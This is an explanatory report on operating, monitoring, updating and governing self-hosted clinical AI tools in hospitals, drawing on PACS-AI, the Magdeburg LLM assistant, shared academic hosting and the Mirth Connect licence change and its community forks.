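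A hypothetical example shows why this concentration matters. Suppose 100 hospitals host their own copies of a tool, each with a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year, while a vendor serving all 100 would have a 1% chance. Choosing the vendor halves each hospital's risk and lowers the average number of hospitals breached per year from two to one. But a breach at the vendor affects all 100 at once. If breaches of the self-hosted systems are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that five or more hospitals are breached in the same year, and the unaffected hospitals can help by taking patients. A single hospital could therefore sensibly choose the vendor even if a regional health authority would prefer that the hospitals not all choose the same one.

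Self-hosted systems can share vulnerabilities. If 100 hospitals run the same version of MONAI, a security flaw in it exposes all of them. An attacker would still have to get into each network separately, and hospitals that patched the flaw quickly would no longer be exposed to it.

A vendor can also fail without being attacked. In October 2026, Silicon Practice, which supplied websites and online consultations to family doctors, entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. There was no data breach, but hundreds of practices in England and Wales lost websites and online services that they could not restart themselves. IBTimes UK's *Hundreds of NHS GP Websites Go Offline* (2026) reported warnings that some patients' requests might never have arrived.

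## Running, monitoring and updating the service

Even without an attack, a server can send a model the wrong scan or give worse results after a routine software update, so staff have to check for these faults every day. The fullest public account of this work on an open imaging platform comes from PACS-AI, which six Canadian institutions have installed.

### How an angiogram passes through PACS-AI

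The Montreal Heart Institute runs PACS-AI on coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Doctors treating a heart attack want to know the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Ultrasound can measure it but often isn't available during the procedure, so the CathEF model estimates it from the angiogram. The DeepRV model uses the same videos to grade how well the right ventricle pumps, and the DeepCORO-CLIP model uses them to look for narrowed arteries.

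In the system Kadoury and colleagues describe, a control program checks the hospital's image archive about every 60 seconds for new studies, each of which is the set of images from one examination. The program reads the images' metadata and, once the recording is complete, copies each eligible study to a local Orthanc server. Configurable rules then determine which models run, based on the type of image, the site, the care pathway and the patient's consent. Each model runs in its own container on the hospital's hardware. CathEF and DeepRV take about 4 seconds, and DeepCORO-CLIP takes about 18.

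The platform writes the result back to the archive, and the clinician sees it in a viewer built from OHIF. Models that outline structures return an overlay that the clinician can edit. An abnormal result raises a flag on a worklist so that staff can arrange an early ultrasound, but nothing happens to the patient until a clinician has reviewed the result. The clinician can agree or disagree, correct the result and give a reason, and the platform stores this feedback with the model's version number. If a model didn't run, the worklist shows why, because a clinician could otherwise mistake a missing flag for a normal result.

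### What the operating figures show

Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal installation processed 413 studies and created 607 jobs, each applying one model to one study. Of these, 515 (84.8%) completed and 92 failed. All 92 failed because the platform had fetched a study with no diagnostic coronary angiogram and rejected the job before the model ran. Every job that reached a model finished, so reducing the 15% failure rate would require changing the rules for selecting studies rather than the models.

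The institute has 25 users, 80% of whom remain active. Over six months, clinicians went from consulting results in about 50 procedures a month to about 110. The platform processed roughly 260 studies a month at the summer's rate, so clinicians probably looked at the results for fewer than half of them.

In the 13 weeks to 3 August, clinicians left 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the reports returned, and 498 (78.1%) were positive. The ratings cover every registered model at the institute, including some in silent running, not just the angiography models.

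The 78.1% approval rate covers only the reports that clinicians rated, so it doesn't measure the platform's accuracy. The 638 ratings, at 14.9% coverage, imply about 4,280 reports, of which some 3,640 went unrated. The overall approval rate would be 97% if clinicians would have approved all the unrated reports, and 12% if they would have approved none. The ratings can't narrow this range much because clinicians chose which reports to rate, and Kadoury and colleagues say clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than those where everything agrees.

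Approving a result also doesn't make it correct. A cardiologist who sees an estimated ejection fraction of 45% during a procedure may have no ultrasound to compare it with. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 reported a missed finding, 33 disagreed with a measurement, and 19 reported that the model had used the wrong images or named the wrong side of the body. Some complaints were not about accuracy, with 24 objecting to unclear or wordy text and 14 to slow results. Ratings help identify such faults but are a poor way to estimate how common they are.

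A hospital needs a random sample to estimate how often its AI is wrong. For tools that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI called normal. PACS-AI users could do much the same by checking, say, 100 randomly chosen reports every quarter against the later ultrasound.

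Separate studies measured accuracy. In 207 patients at the Montreal and Ottawa heart institutes, CathEF had an AUC of 0.84 for detecting an ejection fraction of 50% or less, and 0.90 for 40% or less. DeepRV had an AUC of 0.83 in 82 heart attack patients. Its negative results were right 95.8% of the time but its positive results only 27.7%, so it is better at ruling out a weak right ventricle than at finding one. Kadoury and colleagues also list an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than chance, for heart attacks caused by a blocked right coronary artery. This is a serious weakness because these patients are the most likely to have damage to the right ventricle.

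Montreal and Ottawa are also the only sites using the platform prospectively. The other four mainly run it on past scans, and there are no usage figures for them. The team built the platform it is reporting on, and its lead has a pending patent on analysing angiograms automatically. The team claims only that deployment is feasible and that the models can distinguish between patients, and it has not measured whether patients do better.

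### Readiness levels and the registry audit

PACS-AI keeps a registry of its models and publishes a readiness level for each model family. The last column adds what a hospital would still need to find out.

| Level | Meaning | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model runs on the platform | Whether it is accurate |
| R2 | Its developers have validated it internally | Whether it works elsewhere |
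| R3 | It has passed validation on outside data | Whether it works here, on live cases |
| R4 | A hospital has deployed it prospectively | Whether patients benefit |

Only CathEF and DeepRV have completed prospective deployment. MedGemma, which drafts chest X-ray reports, is at R1. Kadoury and colleagues say its inclusion shows that the platform can run such a model, not that the model is ready for clinical use.

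Each model also needs a "model facts" label before clinicians can see its results. The label lists the intended use, the eligible patients, performance by subgroup, known failures and the date of the last revalidation.

The team audited the registry and found several defects. The team couldn't build clean copies of the heart ultrasound models because files were missing, including the one that identifies which view of the heart an image shows. Several other models lacked their weights, and one label listed the wrong type of scan. None of the affected models had reached clinical display.

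The ultrasound models were nevertheless at R3, because published studies had tested them at several hospitals. The level describes the evidence about a model, not the condition of the copy on the server, so a hospital should record both. It should also try to rebuild each model from its stored files at least once a year. Otherwise it may not discover a missing file until it has to replace a failed server.

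The team also ships each model with ten benchmark examinations. Each centre runs the model on them before deployment and checks that its predictions match those the developers got. Kadoury and colleagues introduced this check after different versions of PyTorch had changed results.

Ten benchmark examinations are enough to catch a fault that affects most scans, such as wrongly scaled brightness, but too few to reliably catch a rarer one. If an update changes the result in 20% of cases, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If it changes 5%, the chance is 60%, and a hospital would need 59 examinations to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. The examinations should cover the hospital's own scanners and include some difficult cases. This kind of benchmark only tests whether the model behaves as it did before, so it can't detect errors the model was already making.

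### Silent running

A model that has done well on archived cases should next run silently on live ones. This can expose problems that don't show up in archived cases, such as incomplete studies, results that arrive too late to use, and records that staff fill in only after the decision. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including one of a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. That model did markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests.

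*The silent trial*, written by that model's developers, advises that a hospital needs enough patients to finish in a reasonable time, people who can assess the model, somewhere to store the data, and a clinician who will champion the project. The number of patients is often the obstacle. Suppose a hospital scans 20 people a day for pulmonary embolism and wants to test the tool on 100 real embolisms. Silent running takes 50 days if 10% of scans show an embolism, but 250 days if only 2% do. In the slower case, the hospital may have to accept a less certain answer or pool its results with other sites.

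Staff also have to determine the correct answer for each case without using the model's output. They should decide beforehand what a reviewer will do after noticing that the silent model flagged an embolism the radiologist missed. Telling the treating doctor would let the model's output affect care, which a silent test is meant to prevent, but withholding the finding would be hard to defend.

There is no standard method for running silent trials. A review led by Adelaide University found that hospitals vary widely in how they run them and what they measure, and that some trials relied on measures of little clinical use (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). The researchers are now developing guidance.

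Because nobody sees the output, silent running can't show how clinicians will react to it. They might ignore a good tool or trust a bad one too much. A hospital can reduce this risk by releasing the tool to a few users first and watching how often they override it.

### Watching for drift

After release, the hospital has to check whether the model still works as well as it did in testing. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it often takes longer to obtain than other signals because someone has to establish the correct answers.

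| Signal | Example of a warning | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Half the scans now come from a new scanner | No |
| Outputs | The share of patients flagged rises | No |
| Operation | More jobs fail or arrive late | No |
| Clinicians' response | Overrides double in one department | No |
| Accuracy | The model misses more cases in a random sample | Yes |

A hospital shouldn't rely only on its model's overall AUC, because it might miss problems like those in the studies El Arab and colleagues reviewed. One study found clinically important changes in the data without any obvious change in overall performance. Another found that predicted risks had become too high or too low even though the model still ranked patients about as well as before. In a third, false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer.

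A useful model can also appear to get worse because people act on it. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records show a false alarm. If the hospital then retrains the model on those records, the new version may rate such patients as low risk. Reviewers therefore need to know what staff did after each alert.

Some monthly variation in the alert rate is due to chance. The embolism tool in the earlier example raised 170 alerts per 1,000 scans. For a share *p* of *n* scans, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.2 percentage points here. If the hospital investigates only when the monthly figure is more than three standard errors from 17%, it would investigate a month with fewer than 135 alerts or more than 205. A hospital with 100 scans a month would expect 17 alerts and, under the same rule, would investigate below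 6 or above 28. Its alert rate could rise by half without triggering a review. Small hospitals should therefore look at several months together, and shouldn't take monthly figures within these limits as proof that nothing has changed.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring deployed AI with formal statistical tests, using separate tests for changes in the data and for falls in performance. Separate tests make sense because the two call for different responses. If more patients have embolisms one winter, the alert rate should rise, and the model needs no repair.

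Health systems often start monitoring their AI late. *State of the AI* describes a team that set out in 2019 to build and deploy its own radiology algorithms but began monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024, when it wrote a plan for each one. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after implementation in 2024, and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy after deployment.

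It is less clear which kind of monitoring works best. El Arab and colleagues found few studies of live monitoring, mostly in radiology and in rich countries, and no trials comparing one system with another. Hospitals have good reasons to monitor, but they can't yet choose a method based on which gives patients better results.

### Updating a model and going back

Updates are the changes a self-hosting hospital controls best, since it decides when to install them. A workable procedure has six steps:

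1. Pin the version. Record the exact code, weights, libraries and settings in use, and turn off automatic updates.
2. Read the changes. Compare the release notes with that record, including the notes for components such as PyTorch.
3. Rerun the benchmarks on a test server and compare every output with the old one.
4. Run the new version silently beside the old one if outputs differ or the change could affect live data.
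5. Release it to a few users, then to everyone, and log the version with each result.
6. Keep the old version ready to restore, and practise restoring it.

The testing an update needs depends on what changes. Full revalidation here means repeating the test on archived local cases, including recent ones, and then running the tool without showing its output to clinicians.

| Change | Testing before clinical use |
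|---|---|
| Layout of the viewer | Check the display on test patients |
| Security patch that leaves all benchmark outputs identical | Benchmarks and a check of the connections |
| New PyTorch version or image-processing code | Benchmarks; full revalidation if results change materially |
| New alert threshold | Recalculate missed cases and false alarms on archived scans |
| New scanner, scanning protocol or record template | Silent running on the affected cases; full revalidation if performance shifts |
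| New weights, language model or prompt | Full revalidation |
| New patient group or purpose | Full revalidation and a new legal check |

The hospital has to decide what counts as a material change before it sees the new outputs. For an ejection fraction, it might accept a difference of one percentage point unless the result crosses the 40% line. Language models can word an answer differently each time, so staff should compare the facts instead of the exact text.

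*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns against testing a clinical AI tool only on a fixed set of cases. Those cases can show that an old fault has returned, but current patients may differ from them, so the paper recommends that clinicians also review new cases. The same advice applies when a hospital uses a second AI model to grade the first, because an update to the grading model can make the clinical tool seem to improve or decline even when the tool itself has not changed.

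Restoring an earlier version of the tool can be difficult. The old container may not read records that the new version has altered, and someone may have deleted the old weights to save space. If the hospital updated to fix a security fault, restoring the old version would bring the fault back, so it may be safer to switch the tool off. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) treats such fallback methods as necessary alongside monitoring. In a hospital, that means clinicians must still be able to do the job without the tool.

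Restoring the old version also doesn't correct the results already in patients' records. If a faulty version ran for four days on 20 scans a day, somebody has to find and review those 80 scans. The version log makes them easy to find. Without it, the hospital might have to review every scan since the last date it knew the tool was working.

### Who does the work and who can stop it

Each tool needs named people, including a clinical owner and a technical owner, with the time and authority to look after it. One person can hold several roles in a small hospital, but both owners should have deputies.

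| Role | Main duties | What tends to fail if the post is vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | Sets the permitted use, reviews errors, trains users | Nobody can judge whether a change in alerts matters to patients |
| Technical owner | Runs benchmarks, investigates failed jobs, installs and reverses updates | The old version keeps running and nobody knows how to rebuild it |
| Security lead | Follows vulnerability notices, controls accounts | Known faults and former staff's accounts stay open |
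| Data protection lead | Controls access, logging and deletion | New uses of patient data begin without review |
| Oversight committee | Approves, restricts and stops tools | A department decides alone whether to keep its own project |

PACS-AI's privacy assessment, carried out under Quebec's health information law, created tasks for the data protection lead. The imaging consent form now mentions AI, and the project logs who looked at what and why and sets dates for destroying data. Each site also checks its configuration against local law before starting.

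The committee needs the power to overrule the department that uses the tool. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, would let the committee retire a tool without that department's agreement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar group for radiology, in which senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers can suspend a tool or limit its use. A committee that meets monthly is too slow for an emergency, so somebody on duty should be able to switch the tool off at once. The committee should then decide when it can restart.

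*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) describes a hospital's first 18 months of running AI it had developed itself for patient intake, cancer case meetings and drug dosing in the Chinese province of Hebei. The hospital had to suspend one of the three services because it wasn't clear who had authority over model updates. The paper also reports a suspension of the cancer tool, possibly the same one, because doctors were unsure how much weight to give its recommendations. Managers then classed the tool's output as advice and wrote down who was responsible for what.

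Despite the disputes, the intake service ran for more than a year and handled over 24,000 patient interactions. Staff of the hospital and its university, who wrote the account, argue that organisations work out good governance by running real systems and can't specify all of it in advance. That is plausible for details such as who attends which meeting. But every tool raises the question of who may update the model, and a hospital can easily answer it before the first patient uses the tool.

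A model often loses its owner when a researcher changes jobs. Its flags keep appearing, so clinicians have no reason to suspect a problem, but complaints go unread and nobody tests the model when a new scanner arrives. One safeguard is to list an owner for every model in the registry and return a model to silent running if it has had no owner for, say, 30 days.

Health systems need enough staff to support the AI tools they deploy. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* estimates that one technical specialist can support 10 to 15 deployed tools, though it gives no data for this. PACS-AI's registry alone contains ten model families. If all ten reached clinical use, supporting them could take most of one specialist's time, not counting clinicians' hours.

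### What users gained at Magdeburg

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends partly on how much people use the service. Magdeburg's university hospital launched its self-hosted Llama assistant in March 2025. Two months later, Grünig and colleagues surveyed its 322 registered users and received 91 complete responses. About 62% of respondents used the assistant at least weekly, and 40 (44%) said it saved them at least 30 minutes a week.

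Those 40 people would be saving at least 20 hours a week between them, about half of one full-time job. The total is probably higher, since others reported smaller savings and most users didn't reply. But the figures are users' own estimates, enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply, and the team that built the assistant also ran the survey. The result suggests that some staff at a hospital considering a similar service would find it useful, but it doesn't measure the return on investment.

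Users were less impressed by the quality of the answers, which 34 people criticised. Twelve of them mentioned false answers, such as invented references. Some asked for training, the ability to upload documents, or a link to the hospital's record system. Linking to the record system would make the assistant more useful but also much riskier, because it would connect a model known to invent facts to patients' notes.

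Health professionals were already using the assistant for decision support. A hospital may launch a chatbot for letters and translations and later find that doctors are asking it about treatment. The clinical owner should check regularly for such uses, because they can change the tool's legal status and the testing it needs.

The model's licence is another question for the technical owner. Magdeburg runs Llama 3.2-Vision 90B, which falls under Meta's EU restriction on multimodal models. Grünig and colleagues call the model open source and don't discuss this restriction. It isn't clear how the restriction applies to a public university hospital, or whether Magdeburg has separate permission. A licence check belongs in the update procedure, because a new version in the same model family can have different terms.

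Grünig and colleagues put the cost of the hospital's locally hosted system at €150 per million tokens, compared with €10 to €15 for output from a commercial service. Their calculation assumes 12 hours of use every working day for two years and leaves out maintenance and upgrades. They accept the higher cost because local hosting keeps sensitive data in-house and avoids dependence on an outside provider.

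### Staffing and sharing a service

Dutch universities face many of the same problems. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb et al., 2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop with more than 80 people from universities, national computing organisations and similar bodies. The participants had practical experience of running language models for large institutions, but the workshop wasn't a survey and didn't focus on hospitals.

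Modest hardware was often enough. Nebula, a service at VU Amsterdam, handles up to about 35 simultaneous users with two graphics cards. Staffing grew more than some expected. Blablador, a larger German service presented at the workshop, began largely as one person's work and now has a team of four, which is hiring more people.

Demand on the Blablador service depended more on what users did than on how many there were. Automated agents and benchmark tests could use far more computing power than ordinary conversations, so its operators had to limit how many requests each user could send. A hospital that runs a scribe and a research agent on the same GPUs should reserve capacity for the scribe. Otherwise, a researcher's overnight job could still be running when the clinic opens in the morning and delay its notes.

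Ahmed and colleagues recommend that a university service give a model a fixed alias, such as "general", so that the service can replace the model without breaking users' programs. In a clinic, the alias would hide updates from the people relying on the results. A hospital can still use one if the log records the exact version behind each answer and nobody changes the model behind the alias without running the tests above.

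Nebula's gateway logs token counts and active users but deliberately doesn't keep conversations, which protects privacy. However, a hospital investigating a harmful answer would need the model's inputs and outputs. It could store the full text for clinical uses, with strict access controls and a deletion date, and keep only counts for general office use.

Feedback can also go unaddressed. The workshop did not settle who should act on complaints when one portal offers many models, or how long the service should support each model. A central team that runs the servers can't judge whether a summary of a cancer patient's history is safe, so each clinical use needs its own owner even when the hardware is shared.

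Sharing is most useful for work that is the same at every hospital. Suppose three hospitals each employ two engineers. If the hospitals work separately, each engineer is on call every second week, and if one resigns, the other is on call every week. If they pool the work, each engineer is on call one week in six. The group also needs only one set of spare cards and can build each container once.

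| Shared team | Each hospital |
|---|---|
| Servers, on-call cover and backups | Link to its own archive and records |
| Building and patching containers | Tests on its own patients |
| Common benchmarks | Silent running and alert thresholds |
| Comparing error patterns between sites | Clinical owner and power to stop the tool |

Ahmed and colleagues doubt that institutions sharing a service will easily agree on who hosts which model, because their budgets and expectations of reliability differ. Universities may tolerate a planned shutdown that an emergency department can't. One failed server would also affect every member at once. Before joining, a hospital should agree on the hours of support, the notice it will get of updates and how it can leave. If the tool is an in-house medical device, hospitals that belong to separate legal entities may not be allowed to share access to it.

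Hospitals might share monitoring even where they can't share the tool. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used a computer simulation to test whether such a service is feasible for radiology. Small hospitals would gain the most, because several sites together could notice in a few weeks a change that one site might need a year to see. But a simulation can't show that hospitals would agree on common definitions or respond to the warnings.

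### Monitoring a purchased tool

A hospital that buys a tool still has to do much of this work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a split in which the developer tracks drift and system stability, while the organisation using a professional tool checks whether it is safe in the clinical workflow. A hospital that hosts an open tool itself also has to track drift and stability.

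| Task | Self-hosted open tool | Purchased tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the service running | Hospital | Mostly the vendor |
| Tracking drift across many sites | Hospital, unless it joins a shared service | Vendor |
| Checking accuracy on local patients | Hospital | Hospital, with any data the vendor supplies |
| Watching overrides and workarounds | Hospital | Hospital |
| Deciding when to update | Hospital | Often the vendor |
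| Stopping clinical use | Hospital | Hospital |

Commercial imaging platforms offer more ready-made monitoring than most open software. Kadoury and colleagues list drift detection and override tracking at Aidoc, and round-the-clock monitoring at Blackford. A vendor with 100 customers may also notice a fault that would look like chance at any one of them. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A buyer should ask to see the vendor's surveillance plan and a recent report produced under it.

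A vendor's average results across all customers can hide a problem at one hospital. The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different sites, so a good average wouldn't show that a particular hospital had chosen the right one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the purchase contract state who monitors what, including missed cases, differences between patient groups, doctors' overrides and use outside the instructions. The vendor can't see most of these without the hospital's help.

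Updates are the biggest difference. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a report on a meeting of about 50 US health executives, academics and sponsors, describes health systems that review new tools carefully but have little to say about what happens 18 months later. Vendors also switch on AI features in products a hospital already owns, and the hospital's committee may never review those features. Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health told the meeting that no health system could monitor all of this alone, and predicted that hospitals would choose partners partly by how well those partners monitor it for them.

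A hospital can detect some unannounced updates by running the same 50 test cases through the product every week. If an imaging tool has always given those cases the same scores and then gives different ones, something has changed. This only works if the vendor provides a test environment, so the hospital should ask for one before signing. The contract should also require a version number on every result, notice of changes to the model, and enough time to test them. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* proposes treating any unannounced model update as a safety event, with the same review as a new tool. That would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake but reasonable for new weights in a tool that sets the order in which radiologists read scans.

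## Local changes, forks and the end of support

A hospital that hosts an open tool can change the code, but each change it doesn't contribute to the upstream project makes later updates harder to install. If the project closes or moves to a proprietary licence, the free updates stop.

### Five ways to change an open tool

The ways of adapting a tool differ mostly in how much work each new upstream release causes.

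| Method | Example | Work at each upstream release |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Changing an alert threshold | Check that the setting still works as before |
| Plug-in | Adding the OHIF viewer to an Orthanc server | Check that the two still fit together |
| Change contributed upstream | Sending a bug fix to OHIF | Only the usual tests, once the maintainers accept it |
| Private patch | Keeping a few altered lines in the hospital's own copy | Reapply the lines and test them |
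| Full fork | Building a separate viewer from OHIF's code | Merge the upstream changes, resolve conflicts and test everything |

A hospital should normally use the first method in the table that meets its needs. Configuration can achieve a lot if the developers planned for it. Kadoury and colleagues added DeepRV, their second heart model, to PACS-AI by changing the configuration. Each model on the platform has a manifest, a file that lists the type of image the model needs, the eligible studies, its container and its output format. The team also publishes instructions that let a language model draft the manifest and the connecting code for a person to review.

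A plug-in is separate code that the main program loads through an interface designed for plug-ins. If the upstream developers change that interface, the plug-in may stop working, but the hospital knows where to look for the fault.

Contributing a change upstream takes more effort at the start. The hospital's developer usually describes the problem in the project's issue tracker, asks whether the maintainers want a fix, and sends a small change with a test that fails without it. The maintainers may ask for revisions or refuse the change, perhaps because it suits only one hospital. Until they accept it, the hospital has a private patch. The test files must not contain patient data, and the hospital has to agree to release code that its employees wrote, which can be slow. Vaid and colleagues report that publishing Berta took considerable effort, including an intellectual property agreement.

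### How a fork diverges

Developers usually merge two versions of a program with Git, which compares both with their last common ancestor. If only the hospital or only the upstream project has changed a passage since then, Git keeps that change. If both have changed the same lines, a developer has to decide what the combined code should do.

Suppose a hospital adds three lines to the function that loads scans, to correct the brightness of images from an old scanner. The next upstream release changes other parts of the program and merges without trouble. A year later, the upstream developers split the function in two and move it to a new file, and the hospital puts off that release because the merge looks difficult. Then the upstream developers publish a notice of a security fault in the function, with a fix for the new file, which the hospital's fork doesn't have. A hospital developer has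 to work out whether the old function has the same fault and, if so, write an equivalent fix by hand, while attackers can already read the notice.

Some conflicts are more dangerous because Git can't detect them. If upstream starts recording slice thickness in centimetres and the hospital's own code in another file is still written for millimetres, the two merge cleanly and the program calculates the wrong volumes. Only a test on scans with known volumes would reveal the error, so retesting a fork can take longer than merging it.

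Some teams fork a project to build a different product. PACS-AI, a fork of the OHIF viewer, adds a model registry, a service for running models and a form for clinicians' feedback, most of which a general image viewer doesn't need. Two of OHIF's leaders helped write the account of PACS-AI, so the fork's developers have unusually good access to the upstream project. PACS-AI saves its results in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which other viewers can read, so a hospital that stopped using the fork would keep those results.

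Alberta's scribe is a less typical case, because the closed version and Berta grew side by side. Overlapping teams developed them, and improvements that had worked in the closed version's pilot went into the public one. The two share some of their code, but each has its own maintenance, so a fault in the shared part needs fixing twice. (GitHub uses "fork" more loosely for any copy of a repository that a user makes on the site, even one that nobody ever changes. Berta's seven forks there don't mean that seven teams are developing it.)

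### What a fork costs to maintain

If upstream publishes six releases a year, and each takes an assumed 16 hours to merge into the fork and 40 hours to retest, the yearly work is 6 × (16 + 40) = 336 hours. At about 1,700 working hours a year, that is about a fifth of a full-time post, or roughly $30,000 at the $150,000 assumed earlier for a specialist. A fork of OHIF, which has two or three stable releases a year, would take 112 to 168 hours a year with the same assumed hours per release.

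The fork itself adds 96 hours of merging, plus the time needed to test the hospital's own features. A hospital running the unmodified program would also have to do the rest of the testing for each release.

Ten hospitals with separate forks would spend 3,360 hours a year, or about two full-time posts, doing nearly the same work. If they shared one fork, a single team could do the merging. Testing is harder to share because each hospital has its own scanners and connections. The table assumes that 24 of the 40 testing hours cover things that are the same at every hospital, and that each hospital in a shared arrangement spends two hours a month on coordination.

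| Ten hospitals, hours per year | Merging | Testing | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forks | 960 | 2,400 | 0 | 3,360 |
| One shared fork | 96 | 1,104 | 240 | 1,440 |
| No fork, separate tests | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| No fork, shared tests | 0 | 1,104 | 240 | 1,344 |

The shared fork saves 1,920 hours compared with separate forks. Most of the saving comes from sharing the tests, which the hospitals could do without a fork. Ten hospitals that run the same unmodified program but test it separately waste more time than ten that share a fork.

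The saving lasts only while the hospitals accept the same code. They need someone to decide what goes into each release, a rule for urgent security fixes, and a written list of every difference from upstream. Local preferences should go into settings or plug-ins. A hospital that insists on its own version will have to maintain a private patch on top of the shared fork. Coordination would cancel the whole saving only if it took each hospital 18 hours a month, which is unlikely if the group agrees on what the tool is for. The ban on transferring in-house devices may also limit what the hospitals can share.

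### How Mirth Connect became proprietary

A hospital can also end up depending on an unplanned fork when the original project closes its code, as happened to users of Mirth Connect in 2025.

Mirth Connect is an integration engine, not AI. It converts and delivers messages, such as laboratory results for a patient's record, between hospital systems that use different formats. Staff set up a channel for each connection, which defines where messages come from, how to filter or convert them, and where they go. A hospital's AI can depend on such an engine, for example to deliver the blood counts used in a sepsis score. The case is also relevant to AI tools that don't use Mirth, because the owner of an open imaging toolkit could change the licence in the same way.

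The Mirth Connect engine was first released as open-source software in July 2006. Quality Systems, the parent company of NextGen Healthcare, bought its maker for about $59 million in 2013. According to IntuitionLabs' *Mirth Connect Explained* (2026), NextGen promised in 2018 to "remain committed to the stewardship" of the open-source project. NextGen says the engine powers a third of the public health information exchanges in the US, which pass records between healthcare organisations.

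On 19 March 2025, NextGen announced that Mirth Connect would be proprietary from version 4.6, making 4.5.2 the last open release. In *A New Era for Mirth® Connect by NextGen Healthcare*, Chebli (2025) wrote that the company wanted to secure the engine's future, simplify its licensing, keep it in line with industry standards and pay for new features. NextGen also wanted a direct relationship with every user. The announcement has no figures for how many organisations were using the engine without paying, or what they cost the company. Still, most free users of Orthanc pay nothing towards its upkeep either, and a company that employs the developers of a free product has an obvious reason to start charging.

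NextGen could change the terms because it held the rights to offer the engine under two licences, one open and one commercial. The open licence on earlier versions remains valid, but neither it nor a promise of stewardship like the one from 2018 obliges the company to publish later ones.

Chebli gave open-source users the choice of staying on their current version, moving up to 4.5.2, or buying a licence for 4.6. NextGen left the old code and discussion boards online. It also offered a free licence for approved research at non-profit institutions, which wouldn't cover a hospital's routine laboratory traffic. IntuitionLabs notes that this licence lasts one year and excludes support.

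*The End of Open Source Mirth Connect*, a post for users of integration software, predicted a community fork because so many organisations used the engine and the 4.5.2 code was still available; two forks followed.

### BridgeLink and the Open Integration Engine

Innovar Healthcare (2025), an integration company in Alabama, launched the first fork, BridgeLink, on 18 March, a day before NextGen's announcement. It had heard reports that NextGen might restrict the code. The July 2025 version included critical security patches and a new tool for translating codes between systems, according to *Innovar Releases BridgeLink 4.5.4* (Innovar Healthcare, 2025). In *The Market Has Spoken* (2026), Innovar claimed more than 10,000 downloads by January 2026, but one hospital can download a program many times, so the count is a poor measure of how many hospitals rely on it.

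BridgeLink is open source, but it is also a commercial product. Innovar Healthcare offers to move hospitals' existing Mirth channels to it, and AWS Marketplace's *BridgeLink® Standard Edition an Open Source Mirth Connect Fork* lists an edition priced by use. A hospital that leaves NextGen for BridgeLink therefore still depends on one company's plans, although it gets open code that somebody else could fork again.

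A group of long-term Mirth contributors started the second fork, the Open Integration Engine (OIE), so that no single company would control it. Wikipedia's unreviewed *Draft:Open Integration Engine* lists the firm Zen Healthcare IT as an early backer, from April 2025. *Eclipse Open Integration Engine* (Richardson, 2026) is a proposal to move the project to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects and doesn't sell the software. According to the proposal, OIE had made two public releases by June 2026 and was preparing a third. The project had 20 contributors, seven of them new in the latest test release, and promised two feature versions a year.

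The Eclipse Foundation accepted OIE after a review in July 2026 and now owns the project's name. Its page, *Eclipse Open Integration Engine*, still lists the project as incubating. The foundation's statistics for OIE have shown no activity, probably because the developers kept working in their existing repositories. Like Orthanc's GitHub mirror, the page is a misleading guide to how active development is.

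OIE has commercial interests behind it too. Paul Richardson, who wrote the proposal and is one of the project's three leads, runs NovaMap Health, which sells support and hosting for the engine. NovaMap Health's *OIE is now Eclipse Open Integration Engine* reports that the company donated a free plug-in for encrypted connections. The company's customers include NHS Norfolk and Suffolk, a regional health body in England that moved to OIE from another engine. NovaMap says nobody can now take the OIE name or put the engine behind a paywall. This is broadly right for the engine itself, but the Mozilla licence lets any company, including NovaMap, sell closed-source add-ons for it.

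NextGen Healthcare's *What's the Difference* argues that hospitals shouldn't rely on either fork, describing both as dependent on third-party developers, without official support, and missing features such as multi-factor login. The point about support is out of date, because Innovar and NovaMap both sell it. The concern about durability is stronger. MLLP Server, another vendor, rates OIE as the closest match for existing Mirth channels but calls its long-term maintenance and response to security faults unproven. Both critics have a commercial interest, but a project founded in April 2025 can't yet have a long record.

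### Security fixes that forks can't copy

Mirth Connect had serious security flaws while it was still open source. In August 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers run code on the server without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and NextGen addressed it in version 4.4.0. SecurityWeek's *Critical Mirth Connect Vulnerability Could Expose Sensitive Healthcare Data* reported that the security firm Horizon3.ai then found a way around the fix, which NextGen closed in 4.4.1. Attackers exploited this second flaw in 2024.

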